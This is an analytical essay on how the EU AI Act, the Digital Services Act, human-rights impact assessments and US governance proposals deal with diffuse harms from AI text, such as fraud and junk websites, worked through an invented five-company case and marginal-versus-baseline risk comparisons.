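The total number of wrong answers can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose an older model answers 100 million questions a year and gets 40% of them wrong, while a newer one answers a billion and gets 29% wrong. The older model produces 40 million wrong answers and the newer one 290 million. Recital 110 supports counting the total, because it describes systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But the definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be specific to those capabilities, and a model can gain users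 just by being cheap. Hacker and colleagues suggest another argument, that newer models' mistakes are more convincing, but they think it leaves at best a "narrow road" to treating false output as a systemic risk.

### How the harm from five models can disappear

Suppose a regulator applies the second reading to the company in the invented case. The company's model plays a part in twenty frauds a year, but an older model with as many users would have played a part in just as many, because it writes scam messages equally well. The number of victims the regulator finds therefore depends on which comparison it makes.

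| Comparison | Victims per year |
|---|---|
| None: the frauds in which this model plays a part | 20 |
| The world with this release and the world without it | 2 |
| This model and an older model with the same number of users | 0 |

The figure of two is the marginal difference. The zero comes from comparing newer with older technology. The other four companies would also get a zero if their models were no better at fraud than older ones. The test wouldn't cover the older models, because they aren't among the most advanced. So 100 people a year could lose their savings to AI-written fraud without any model posing a systemic risk of fraud.

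The comparison also changes over time. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can lose its systemic status when better ones appear, even though people use it as before and it does just as much harm.

Small increases can escape for a similar reason. Suppose that each year's models raise the number of fraud victims by 4% and the regulator ignores any increase below 5%. Starting from 100 victims, the number after twenty years would be

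100 × 1.04^20 = 219.

Every year's releases would have passed the test, even though the number of victims had more than doubled. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. Switzerland's climate law, for example, compared emissions with their 1990 level rather than the previous year's. A regulator could compare AI-written fraud with its 2022 level. This would show whether the market as a whole needs stricter rules, but it would be unfair to blame the newest company for the entire increase since 2022.

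### The case for asking what a release adds

Marginal tests became popular for a good reason. In 2024 governments were considering whether to restrict open-weight models, and some researchers warned that these models could explain how to make dangerous pathogens. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such warnings should compare the models with what people can already use. If a web search gives the same explanation, the model may add little risk. They found that existing research was mostly too weak to establish how much risk open models added.

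The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in a report that July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Without this kind of comparison, regulators could take a useful model away from researchers and small businesses while attackers carried on as before.

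There are also practical reasons to impose the heaviest duties on only a few models. Hacker and colleagues accept that a threshold can spare small companies, make the law clearer and let officials concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. But they object that the Act puts the threshold inside the definition of systemic risk. The Act could instead recognise that an ordinary model can pose such a risk, and separately specify which companies must address it.

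A marginal test is most misleading when a regulator applies it to one release at a time. A single company deciding whether to add a safeguard can't control what its rivals do, but a regulator can require the safeguard from all five. In the invented case, the safeguard protects one person a year if one company adopts it alone and 50 if all five do. The regulator should therefore compare outcomes with and without the rule. This is still a marginal test, but it measures the effect of a decision the regulator can make.

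### What the labelling duties protect

The AI Act's labelling duties apply whether or not a model is among the most advanced. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

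People and organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes and any AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as health or politics. They don't have to label the text if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and not just its spelling, or if an editor has taken control of it and somebody is legally responsible for publishing it.

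The owner of the egg websites would count as a professional user because the sites earn advertising money. An article on how long eggs keep probably concerns public health, so the owner would have to label it or have somebody competent check it. The rule is sensible for a harm that is hard to trace, because a regulator need not show that the article misled anyone. Private individuals needn't label what they write with AI, and the duty to add marks doesn't apply to standard editing, an exception that should cover most people who only want their grammar corrected.

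Labelling rests on the assumption that readers are worse off when they don't know where a text came from. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the voluntary code on labelling, published in June, lists the erosion of trust in public information as one of the risks. But a reader who has to sort through a hundred dull articles still loses time, even if every one is accurately labelled. Fraudsters won't add labels, and they can rewrite a message to remove its mark.

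### When every system is lawful

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reaches a broader conclusion in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026). It argues that EU law works best against illegal content, defective products and harm to identifiable people, and much less well against millions of small, lawful influences that gradually change what people know, how they think or what they do.

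Most of the examples are recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites. A user who pauses on a video about dieting may then see increasingly extreme ones, though each video is legal. With text models, the board worries instead that they present uncertain or disputed knowledge as settled to very large numbers of people. This resembles the loss of variety that Dolezal and colleagues found among AI-generated sites.

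The board also says that one set of authorities checks products and another supervises online services, but societal risks have "no single regulatory owner". An official who receives a complaint about a general loss of trust may find that another authority is responsible for it, or that none is.

Kommerskollegium compares this with the history of chemical regulation. Early European laws dealt with particular substances and did not cover the effects of exposure to many at once, so lawmakers later adopted broader rules. The comparison is a good argument for monitoring AI systems together, but a weaker one for limiting AI text, because nobody yet knows where to set the limit.

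The evidence is also uneven. The board cites large experiments in which changes to social media feeds altered people's emotions and voting. These show that small influences can matter at scale, but not that text models have the same effects. The board also says that researchers still dispute how much filter bubbles matter, and that direct evidence of effects on trade is limited.

The EU's definition of systemic risk includes society as a whole, so "blind spot" is also too strong if it means that EU law never mentions these harms. The board's point about enforcement is better, because neither the AI Act nor the EU's law on online platforms sets a level of damage to public knowledge at which a regulator must act. The board wants regulators to use existing laws more fully, with better access to companies' data, and doesn't propose a new one.

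### Platforms and public debate

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to covering aggregate harm. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce several kinds of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues list these as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public security, public health and minors.

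The duty applies to these companies whether or not they are technically advanced, and it covers risks that don't affect a market. If a large search engine gave false answers about how to vote, its owner would have to consider the effect on the election as a whole, without anyone having to prove that a particular voter lost anything.

The weakness is that the duty depends on where the text appears. A false answer falls under the DSA if a model gives it inside a large search engine, but usually not if the same model gives it in a separate chatbot. Hacker and colleagues therefore want companies to assess the model and the platform together, because a recommender system can spread one model's mistake to millions of people.

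A user threshold can also miss a combined effect. Suppose each of the five companies in the invented case ran a platform with 20 million users in the EU. Together they would reach up to 100 million people, but none would have to make the assessment. It is reasonable to spare smaller companies this work, but the threshold isn't a good guide to how much damage they do together.

### Human-rights impact assessments

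Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, argue that AI researchers focus too much on the properties of models and too little on the people who may be harmed. They draw on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which expect companies to identify, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights. The principles aren't legally binding, but they cover harms a company only contributes to as well as harms it causes alone.

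In a human-rights impact assessment, a company works out whose rights a product could affect, consults those people and changes the product where necessary. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that companies should do this from the time they design an AI system until they withdraw it, and that marginalised groups must take part. Some of the legal duties it proposes, including remedies for victims, go well beyond the current rules on general-purpose models.

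This method could reveal harms that don't show up in averages. If fraudsters were targeting recently widowed people, an assessment that included widowed people might reveal it. The company could then design a safeguard for this group before the release, when nobody knows which of them would otherwise lose their savings.

A human-rights assessment would probably miss a loss of two minutes for everyone. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that the language of rights may not express some collective goods adequately. They defend rights as a set of particularly important claims, not as the whole of AI ethics. That limit is reasonable, but it means a company could complete an excellent human-rights assessment and still have to separately assess the company's effects on the shared information supply.

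### The American accord and Amodei's proposals

The gap extends beyond Europe. A forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they cover 29 kinds of risk. The average is 0.64, and economic and societal risks get almost no coverage. These are one person's scores, so the exact average matters less than the pattern.

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

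If the standards require a company to close fraudsters' accounts or keep records of its model's output, an auditor could check whether it does. But an audit of one company's controls doesn't measure several companies' combined effect on the web. The accord also creates no obvious way for a reader or a fraud victim to complain, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face only bad publicity.

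Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Risk assessments could cover fraud or damage to public knowledge if the law required it. The rest of the plan mainly addresses sudden increases in capability. In the invented case, a ninety-day wait before building a stronger model would not help the 100 people a year who lose their savings because of models already in use.

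A demanding standard of proof could exclude diffuse harm. Under an earlier bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Such a standard protects companies from arbitrary bans, and it might work for a model that could help someone make a weapon. But damage that builds up slowly across many models is unlikely to meet it, because no single release makes a catastrophe imminent.

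### The invented release under the rules

Suppose the company in the invented case releases its model in the EU as a hosted chatbot, and training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. The AI Act would require the company to evaluate the model and look for systemic risks. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to the harms, under the interpretation that Hacker and colleagues think prevails.

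| Harm | What the company must assess | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty fraud victims a year | Any manipulation or fraud to which the advanced model adds significantly | Scams that older models would write just as well |
| Two minutes lost by each person | Probably nothing | The whole 3.3 million hours |
| Possible loss of trust in the web | Foreseeable harm to society that the advanced model makes significantly worse | Damage that many ordinary models do together |

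The company would also have to mark the chatbot's text as AI-generated, whatever the size of the harm. If a large search engine listed junk articles written with the model, the DSA might require the search engine's owner to assess their effect on public debate. The fraudsters would be breaking other laws, but that wouldn't show that the company had done too little to stop them.

A reader or a fraud victim could complain about the chatbot under the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* sets out that anyone with grounds to think somebody has breached the Act may complain to the authority that supervises the product. Complaining is much easier than bringing a climate case to the European Court of Human Rights, because complainants don't have to show that they are victims. If the company had failed to mark its text, for example, a reader could report this without showing that the unmarked text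 had harmed her. The complaint would go to the Commission's AI Office, because the company provides both the model and the chatbot.

The same form can't be used to complain about the duty to assess systemic risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes alleged breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for those breaches, but only businesses that build AI systems on somebody else's model can use it. A company that sells a website builder based on such a model could therefore complain that the model's developer hadn't assessed the risk of junk text, even though the company may profit from that text. A reader who has to sort through the text could not make the same complaint through either channel.

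The company's employees could still report the problem to the Commission through a whistleblower tool, and the Commission's panel of independent scientists could issue an alert about the model. If the Commission then found a breach, it could fine the company or order it to reduce the risk. A fine would not compensate the people who had lost their savings. To get compensation, they would still have to prove in a national court that this company's model had harmed them.
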